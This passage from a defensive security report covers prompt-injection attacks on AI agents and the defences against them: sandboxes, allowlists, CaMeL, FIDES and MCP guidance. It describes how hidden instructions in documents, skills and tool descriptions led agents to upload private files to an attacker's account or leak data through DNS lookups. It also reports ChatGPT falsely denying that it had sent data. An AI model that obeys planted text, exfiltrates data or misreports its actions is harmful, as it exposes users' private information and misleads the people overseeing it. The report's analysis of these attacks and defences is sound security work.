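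Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day, then closed both reports. Anthropic said it was already tracking the cause of the forged click under LayerX's earlier report, which remained open until a complete fix was ready. It did not treat the panel setting as a vulnerability, because only the extension used it, for tasks the user had already asked to run unattended.

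That argument is reasonable for the panel setting, which nobody outside the extension could reach, but the delay in fixing the forged click is harder to defend. Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before June 9, yet the relevant code in version 1.0.80, released on July 7, was identical to the code Manifold first examined eight versions earlier. By July 14, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly to Manifold's findings.

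### Controls on starting a task

Some defences would have stopped the data from leaving, such as OpenAI's practice of opening only addresses that are already public. The four defences below apply earlier, when a task starts or first reaches private data.

| Control | Reprompt and CometJacking | Forged click |
|---|---|---|
| Never run instructions from a link unasked | Stops both, unless the user chooses to run the prompt | No effect, because the attack does not use a link |
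| Verify that a click is real | No effect, because the victim really clicks the link | Stops a click made by a script |
| Confirm sensitive reads | Gives the user a chance to refuse | Gives the user a chance to refuse, unless "Act without asking" is on |
| Separate the assistant from signed-in sites | Protects accounts the user has disconnected, but not the assistant's memory | Protects sites the user is not signed in to in that browser |

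The rule about links adds only one key press for the user. CoSnitch shows that developers also have to remove old settings that bypass the rule. People may also press Enter without understanding the prompt. Varonis advises users to read a filled-in prompt before running it, but even a careful reader of Reprompt's bird puzzle could not have learned what the server would request later. An assistant could reduce the danger by continuing to treat text from a link as untrusted after the user presses Enter, and by not following further instructions from the pages it opens.

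Manifold says one line of code would make Claude for Chrome reject clicks made by scripts. Anthropic has little reason not to add it, but it would not show whether a request came from the user or an extension. An extension that can create the button can also disguise it as something the user wants to press, and the user's genuine click would pass the check. LayerX's proposals for ClaudeBleed, listed in VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, go further by having Claude for Chrome verify the sender of each command and limit each approval to one use and one specific action.

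Of the four, only confirmation could have interrupted every attack in the table before the assistant read private data. Its weakness, as in the GitHub case, is that people stop reading the requests. LayerX also described "approval looping", in which repeated requests weaken the safeguard.

A confirmation prompt gives no protection if the attacker can approve it. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on a computer. A browser extension that controlled claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the extension could approve the prompts itself. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design. Approval would be harder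 to forge if the browser or operating system displayed the confirmation box outside the web page, because scripts on the page could not click it.

Limiting which accounts the assistant can reach limits what an attacker gets if other defenses fail. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that vendors can patch bugs but no patch changes the authority an agent has while it works. Users can reduce that authority by running the assistant in a separate browser profile, which has its own logins, and signing in there only to the sites a task needs. A separate profile does not help with accounts connected through Copilot or Rovo. The assistant reaches those through permissions that its maker stores, so the user has to disconnect the accounts.

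Using the same Claude account on two computers can also undo the separation. In Weizman's example, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and a malicious extension in their home browser can then run code on the work laptop.

Separation also removes much of the reason for having the assistant in the browser, which is to use sites where the user is already signed in. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely. The design itself supports his doubt more than the missing click check does. The missing check was an ordinary bug with a simple fix, but even a verified click can have the assistant read an email from a stranger while the browser is signed in to the user's other accounts.

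## Files leaving a sandbox through an approved address

The makers of coding agents can confine the commands and programs these agents run to a sandbox, a restricted environment whose limits apply whatever the model decides to do. In two demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude, the sandbox applied its rules correctly, but private data still reached the attacker because the rules allowed an address where the attacker had an account.

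### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox limits a program's access to files, other processes and the network. File rules set which folders the program can read and which it can change. Process rules keep it from interfering with other software on the computer. Any program it starts inherits the same limits.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to build a sandbox. Claude's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can use restrictions built into the user's operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The VM contains only the folders the user has connected.

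File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access.

The sandbox typically sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program that blocks requests to any domain not on an allowlist. An attacker may still persuade the agent to contact a server, but the connection fails unless that server's domain is on the list. This check covers every program the agent runs in the sandbox, unlike the rules on links in chat assistants.

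### Rehberger's upload to another Claude account

In autumn 2025 Anthropic let Claude's code environment connect to the internet. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of domains, mostly for downloading software. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Johann Rehberger describes noticing the first domain on the list, api.anthropic.com, which developers' programs use to access Claude. That address also offers a Files API, which stores uploaded files in the account whose API key is sent with the request.

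In Rehberger's October 2025 demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them. It retrieved the user's last conversation using its new ability to search past chats, and saved it to a file in the sandbox. It then ran a short program that uploaded the file with the attacker's key, so the file appeared in the attacker's account. Each upload could contain up to 30 MB, and the attacker could request several. ZombieAgent, by comparison, needed a separate web request for every character.

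Taking over the model was the least reliable step. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time and treated the key written in the document as suspicious. Disguising the key did not reliably help. Claude complied again once Rehberger surrounded the request with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. On October 30, after he had published his findings, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a process error. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into leaking data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger objected that people would assume the "Package managers only" setting was safe. He suggested that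 the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

### PromptArmor's upload from Claude Cowork

Anthropic had not made that change when it released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files from Cowork the same way.

In this demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a Word document found online. The attacker had disguised the document as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude, and hidden text in it in tiny white letters. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the files with this skill, it uploaded the largest one, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked for approval. The VM blocked almost every other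 outside address but allowed the one used for this upload.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way, in a scenario where a user building an AI tool uploaded a malicious guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that both models were vulnerable but not how often the attack works.

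Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic also encouraged people to let Cowork organise their desktops. It agrees with Willison that it is unfair to expect people who don't program to recognise prompt injection. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the VM.

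Anthropic later described a fix for an attack that matches PromptArmor's, without naming who reported it. A new proxy inside the VM intercepts requests to Anthropic's interface and passes only those with the session token issued to that VM, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also removes a way to make Anthropic's servers fetch outside addresses on the agent's behalf. The proxy has to be in the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's request. Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork and does not say whether the chat service that Rehberger tested has an equivalent.

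### An address does not identify an account

Before this attack, Anthropic thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, but it now considers each entry a permission to use every function at that domain. InfoQ (2026) draws the same lesson. A domain name identifies the company that runs a service but not the customer who will receive the data.

EchoLeak relayed data through Teams, but the Claude attacks needed no relay because the data stayed with Anthropic, in another customer's account. Checking where a trusted service forwards its traffic would not have revealed these attacks.

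Other entries may have the same weakness. Anthropic's published default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has more than 100 entries, including every subdomain of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where anyone can rent storage. Rehberger thought similar attacks through other approved domains were quite possible, but neither he nor PromptArmor demonstrated one. Claude Code's documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out.

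### Checking the account as well as the domain

Cowork's proxy can recognise the right account because Anthropic issued the token it looks for. A company that wants the same protection for other services, such as its cloud storage, has to write a rule for each approved service that distinguishes its own account from everyone else's.

The proxy also has to read the request, but web traffic is normally encrypted, and Claude Code's built-in proxy can read only the domain name the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could supply an approved domain name and connect to a different one. Companies can install their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so it needs protection too.

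Claude Code's cloud sessions already have a narrower check for GitHub. A dedicated proxy accepts requests to GitHub's programming interface only for repositories the user has attached to the session, which resembles Invariant Labs' proposal to limit each session to one repository. This would keep an agent from posting to a stranger's project, but the agent could still leak data through an attached repository if it were public, as the Pacman game was.

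### Domain-name lookups

Before a program connects to a domain, it normally asks the domain name system (DNS) for the matching numerical address. This request can pass through several servers to one run by the domain's owner, who sees the full name requested. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data as part of a name, even if the sandbox blocks the connection itself.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from it, but it could still look up domain names. The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's assessment. No approval box appeared, and when the user asked, ChatGPT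 said it had not sent the data anywhere.

A domain name can have at most 253 characters. Even if each character carried a full byte, a 30 MB file would require more than 100,000 lookups:

30,000,000 / 253 ≈ 119,000

A name and a one-line diagnosis fit in one or two. The channel is therefore poorly suited to stealing whole files, but it can carry the conclusions a model draws from them.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and completed its fix on February 20, 2026. Amazon's cloud business had a similar gap in its AgentCore Code Interpreter, whose "Sandbox" mode still allowed DNS lookups. According to OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), the company updated its documentation but did not patch the behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* adds that a default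 set of permissions could let the interpreter read all of an account's storage and stored secrets, which an attacker could then steal.

It is safer for the proxy to look up a name itself, and only after approving it, as Claude Code's sandbox does. Its proxy also refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to a cloud computer's metadata service, the target of several of Syed's server flaws. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks where a name leads before connecting, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk of DNS rebinding and does not eliminate it.

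### Keeping credentials and unrelated files out

Some products keep keys from the agent so that it cannot leak them. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the VM a temporary token with fewer permissions. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, users can store a key outside the VM, and a proxy adds it to requests for chosen domains after the requests leave the VM. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work.

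An attacker who cannot steal a key can still misuse it, as with tokens kept out of an MCP server's reach. These arrangements also would not have stopped the two uploads, because the attacker supplied the key used for them.

Limiting which files the agent can read helps in both cases. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested employees with a phishing email that asked them to run a prompt in Claude Code, and one employee did. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic argues that the model had nothing unusual to notice because the user had entered the instructions. A sandbox that excluded the key file would have prevented Claude from reading the keys, and a network allowlist without the outside address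 would have prevented it from sending them.

Cowork limited reading to the connected folder, but that folder contained the loan estimate. A user could have reduced the loss by connecting only the files the task required.

### Default settings in late 2026

The two main coding agents have different default settings. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from mid-2026.

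| Agent | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Sandbox off. Once on, commands can read almost the whole computer and write to the project and a temporary folder | Once the sandbox is on, no domain is allowed until someone approves it |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A new VM with a copy of the repository | Allowlist of more than 100 entries |
| Codex on the user's computer | Can write only to the current workspace | Off |
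| Codex in the cloud | An isolated container | On during set-up, then off |

Codex has the safer defaults for preventing exfiltration, but its network setting is easy to misread. If a user turns on network access for local commands, Codex allows every destination unless the user also turns on a separate domain filter. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that combines file and network rules in one profile. For example, a profile can let Codex edit a project but block it from reading the files where developers usually keep passwords.

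Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name them. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator or user has changed that setting.

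Cowork has a similar division, though sources disagree about whether its network rules cover page fetches. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that web searches and page fetches bypass the rules, while Anthropic writes that a company's network settings also apply to fetches. The two sources may be describing different versions of Cowork.

For code that Claude runs in ordinary chats, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists network access as on for individual users and off for new Enterprise customers. It lists it as both on and off for the Team plan, so Team administrators should check the setting. Turning network access off does not affect connected MCP services, which can still send data out.

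Under GitHub's *Network Permissions*, agents that run automatically on the platform can by default reach basic infrastructure, such as certificate services and common package mirrors. Developers add other domains by name.

### What tighter settings cost

With the network off, Claude's chat environment can use only the software already installed and cannot fetch current data, and Claude Code's cloud sessions cannot install packages. Codex installs packages before the agent starts, but the agent cannot add more during a task without network access. Codex's web search uses stored copies of pages by default, which exposes the agent to fewer hostile pages but may give it older information.

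On the user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox breaks some common tools. Docker, which runs software in containers, does not work inside it. Most database programs and plain SSH connections cannot reach even an approved domain, because they ignore the proxy. Git, which developers use to track and share code, can connect over SSH on Linux once the domain is approved, but not on macOS. Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security software. Cowork's VM kept such software from monitoring activity inside it, and Anthropic offers logs that administrators can collect afterwards as a substitute for live monitoring.

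Sandboxing also saves users work, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits need no approval. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that sandboxing reduced the number of requests by 84%.

If a tool doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, users can exclude its commands from the sandbox. An excluded command runs with the user's full access to files and the network. If someone excludes a script in the project folder, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could rewrite the script and run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends giving the sandbox access to one more folder or domain instead, where that is enough, and requiring approval each time an excluded script runs.

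## Permission controls: CaMeL, FIDES and least privilege

A sandbox restricts the commands an agent runs, but the agent can also act through connected services such as email, which the sandbox doesn't cover. Permission controls limit what an agent may read, change or send through any of its tools, and they still apply after an attacker has manipulated the model.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The computer scientists J. H. Saltzer and M. D. Schroeder included it in a list of security principles in 1975. Larkfield's agent had far more access than it needed. The clerk asked about one Danish supplier, but the agent could read every supplier's bank details and email anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised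 to take there.

Each request needs different permissions, and nobody wants to set them by hand every time. A research system called Progent has a language model write rules for each task, specifying which tools the agent can call and with what inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules. Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

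In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on part of the benchmark with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

The researchers then attacked the model that writes Progent's rules by describing the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this may be because the attack was weak, since the milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey.

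### Human approval

Many agents ask the user for permission before they send a message or change a file. There is more evidence that users get too many of these requests than about how many attacks they miss. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, but most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how often an agent would have to interrupt its user. An ordinary agent that ran OpenAI's o3-mini and asked before every action with real consequences could complete only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking. They cite earlier research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people begin to approve prompts without considering them. But their own experiments involved no real users and assumed that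 a person would stop every malicious action.

Experts don't always pay attention either. Willison (2025) mentions in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta suggests keeping approval for agents with a dangerous combination of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

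- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to validate the agent's actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third condition because it also covers, for example, an agent that deletes files but can't send anything out.

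Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that receives a malicious message. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without private data. To remove C, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

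The third option for the email assistant raises the problem of user approval again. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that it shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta acknowledges that users might confirm warnings blindly, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram, published with the rule, that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent with no private data can still post spam if it reads hostile text and can publish. The rule itself is worded more carefully, as a way to avoid only the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

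Applying the rule to each session separately is also not enough when an agent has memory, because a new session can still contain instructions from an earlier one, as with ZombieAgent.

The rule's larger drawback is that it restricts the whole agent because of what some of its data might contain. An assistant that answers customers' emails needs all three properties, even though most of its replies are harmless. CaMeL and FIDES check individual actions instead, so such an agent can keep all three.

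### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In that design, one model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

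1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
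4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If the address is not a known, trusted one, it can ask the user for approval.

The last step corrects a flaw in Willison's original design. A hostile email could not add a step to the plan, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant would then carry out the plan with the wrong recipient. CaMeL calls its records of each value's source and readers "capabilities", and the interpreter copies them to anything the program derives from the value.

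ShadowLeak's email told ChatGPT to open a web address containing an employee's details. CaMeL's planner would not have read that email, so its program would not have included that step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted text can still determine which branch of a program runs if the planner wrote several, but it can't add a new one.

### FIDES: labels for trust and readers

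CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees any results. Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to the results of each step. Both systems use information-flow control, which labels data by source and permitted readers, then checks those labels before each action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything the agent makes from several items is trusted only if all of them are. The confidentiality label can be "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the item.

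For lists of readers, the rule is as follows. Let R(d) be the set of people allowed to read item d. If the agent makes a text x from items d₁ to dₙ, the permitted readers of x are

R(x) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear in both sets. The agent may send x to a recipient r only if r is in R(x), so r must be a permitted reader of every item. If Ann, Ben and Cara can read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev can read another, the agent can send a summary of both only to Ben and Cara.

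FIDES normally treats all of the model's input as a source of its output, because there is no precise way to tell which parts the model used. One email from a stranger would therefore make the agent's next decision untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name. Without reading the email, the planner can pass it to a tool or have an isolated model summarise it.

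FIDES can apply two checks before each tool call. The first allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it, and any input that matters, came from trusted data. The second allows data to be sent only to recipients who are permitted to read it.

### The accounts agent under the readers rule

Larkfield's agent emailed three kinds of private data to an address that looked like the auditors'. With readers' labels, the data might look like this:

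| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Suppliers' bank details | Clerk, finance director, auditors |
| File containing the token | Clerk, finance director, payroll manager |
| Salary records | Finance director, payroll manager |
| Email combining all three | Finance director |

The intruder's address isn't on any of these lists, so the software blocks the final step, sending the email. It would also block the email to the real auditors, because they aren't allowed to see the salaries. An allowlist of recipients would have let the salaries through to the auditors once the company approved their address.

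The rule would not have prevented the takeover. CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside the scope of these defences. The currency converter's altered description could therefore make either planner add the theft to its plan.

How a company combines the two checks therefore matters. Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if either check passes, so that users can deliberately share private information with someone new. Under that rule, Larkfield's email would have gone out, because the system would have treated the poisoned description, and the decision based on it, as trusted. To stop the theft, Larkfield would have had to require every email to pass the readers check and add new recipients to the lists by hand.

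FIDES adds the label of the tool descriptions to everything the model produces, so labelling even one outside developer's tool description as untrusted would make all the agent's decisions untrusted from the start.

A more precise label, allowing only the document store to receive the token, might also have stopped the earlier step in which the agent presented the token to the payroll service. But nobody is likely to write such a label for a token that a contractor left behind by mistake.

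### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo using GPT-4o and attacks written for the tools each agent had. The table compares an ordinary agent, the same agent with labels and checks, and full FIDES with checks, which can also keep untrusted text from the planner. The percentages show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the averages give each group of tasks equal weight.

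| | Ordinary agent | With labels and checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, such as those recorded as successes even though the checks had blocked the action. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open a stored email and follow the instructions in it.

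Hiding untrusted text recovered only some of the tasks the checks had blocked, and it made the travel results worse. Many travel tools were harmless enough to use after reading untrusted text, so the simpler agent could carry on. When the text was hidden, GPT-4o struggled to work with it. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, handled this better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

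CaMeL reduced task completion much less. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% without a defence, and no attack within its scope succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. The two systems ran on different models, so these results don't show which design is better.

AgentDojo supplies no labels, so for the FIDES test Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that one of the benchmark's attacks targeted. The test therefore also had an advantage over real use, where a company has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will target.

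### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, including several of FIDES's designers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the secure agents. In practice, people would have to approve many of an ordinary agent's actions, but the benchmark lets it proceed as if someone had approved them all. An agent with labels needs to ask for approval only when an action fails a check.

With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed in one run of AgentDojo. Labels and checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, which keeps FIDES's checks but also gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions that would fail. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

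PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who mistakenly approves a hostile email lets the agent act on the attacker's instructions without further approval.

### When one agent briefs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent that used one agent to read a database and another to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the same data to an outside address.

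The coordinator's planner never received that instruction, but its program put the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added the email. ServiceNow's agents and Syed's "protocol pivoting" involve the same kind of handover.

Multi-CaMeL divides each request into an instruction and data. The receiving planner can't read the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average success rate of attacks across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

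These averages combine very different results across models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much protection the strongest models gain. The researchers also ran these tests without policies on where data could go, so the figures measure only whether planted text could change an agent's plan.

On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may make these designs more practical because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

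### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the agent has to let a stranger's text determine its actions, which CaMeL and FIDES are designed to prevent.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 such tasks. For example, the agent might discover at a shop's checkout that it has to log in first. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent, which had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools.

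CaMeL's score partly reflects the benchmark's design, because every task requires steps that the agent learns about only along the way. The researchers also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed a possible way around a blocked step. By contrast, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning by the researchers' count, so CaMeL's results there may be a poor guide to how it would perform in open-ended work.

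FIDES has a partial solution. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The planner can limit the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer on whether the emails contain a request. If the answer is yes, the planner can add the meeting without reading the emails, while the isolated model fills in the details. A hostile email can force a false "yes", but that answer can't carry an instruction to send files. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't show how well it works.

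Other researchers accept less flexibility in exchange for better security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Wrong labels, indirect leaks and stolen tokens

The checks are only as reliable as the labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own. They also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as "trusted" if someone forgets to label it. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

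Even correct labels can miss information that leaks indirectly. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a private file mentions a merger. Otherwise that branch never runs, and the interpreter may leave the flag without a private label. Anyone who sees "no" then learns that the file doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL. FIDES also doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues deliberately left this out because a stricter rule would block almost any public action after the agent had used private data. ZombieAgent shows how much an attacker can learn from a sequence of actions.

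Both systems also trust the tools themselves, so they would not have caught postmark-mcp's hidden blind copy. Their checks run in the software around the agent, so they don't apply to someone using a stolen access token, as in the Mittwald case.

### The NSA's guidance on MCP

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released on May 20, 2026, argues that adoption of MCP has outpaced its security and that the protocol leaves too much to individual developers. For instance, logins are optional, and the protocol doesn't require tokens to expire. An approved server can also gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval from the user, which is how rug pulls work.

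Under the guidance, organisations should start with maintained servers, review their code and run them locally when they handle private data. They should also sort tools and models into zones according to the sensitivity of the data. A weather tool could use public data, while tools for health or financial records would sit in a separate, controlled zone. Zoning is a coarser form of information-flow control because it separates groups of tools instead of tracking each item of data, but it is much easier to add to an existing system.

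Within these zones, each tool should run in a sandbox with only the privileges it needs, and software should check its inputs for unexpected values, sizes and sources. The NSA recommends sending outbound traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and types of request. It also advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the company has vetted the tool. This advice addresses the handover problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues later demonstrated. However, the NSA relies on filters to find hidden instructions, while multi-CaMeL keeps the data away from the planner.

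The NSA also wants developers to sign sensitive MCP messages and give them an expiry time, so an attacker can't alter them or resend them later. Signatures would not expose a malicious server, which can sign its own messages correctly.

The remaining recommendations are about finding and investigating problems. Organisations should record every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, keep an inventory of their MCP servers and patch known flaws. They should also regularly scan their networks for servers that require no login or that employees installed without approval.

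## Detection: model resistance, filters, monitors and logs

Permission controls work whether or not anyone notices an attack, but the four defences in this section depend on noticing it. The model may recognise planted instructions and refuse to follow them. A filter can examine text before the model reads it. A monitor can examine each tool call before the software carries it out. Logs and network records can show that private data went somewhere it shouldn't have.

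Filters screen input as it enters, and a model that refuses malicious instructions prevents the attacker from taking control. A monitor can interrupt the attack while the agent is collecting data or sending it out. A company often learns of a theft from its logs only after the data has left, but if it notices early, it can still keep the attacker from taking more.

### How often leading models obey planted instructions

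The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models, and it builds benchmarks from the attacks that work. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection gives the attacker several attempts at each scenario and counts the attack as successful if any attempt works. Model makers report their results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

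OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The test drew on 1,810 attacks and covered coding, computer use and other tools. The rate for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which were 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

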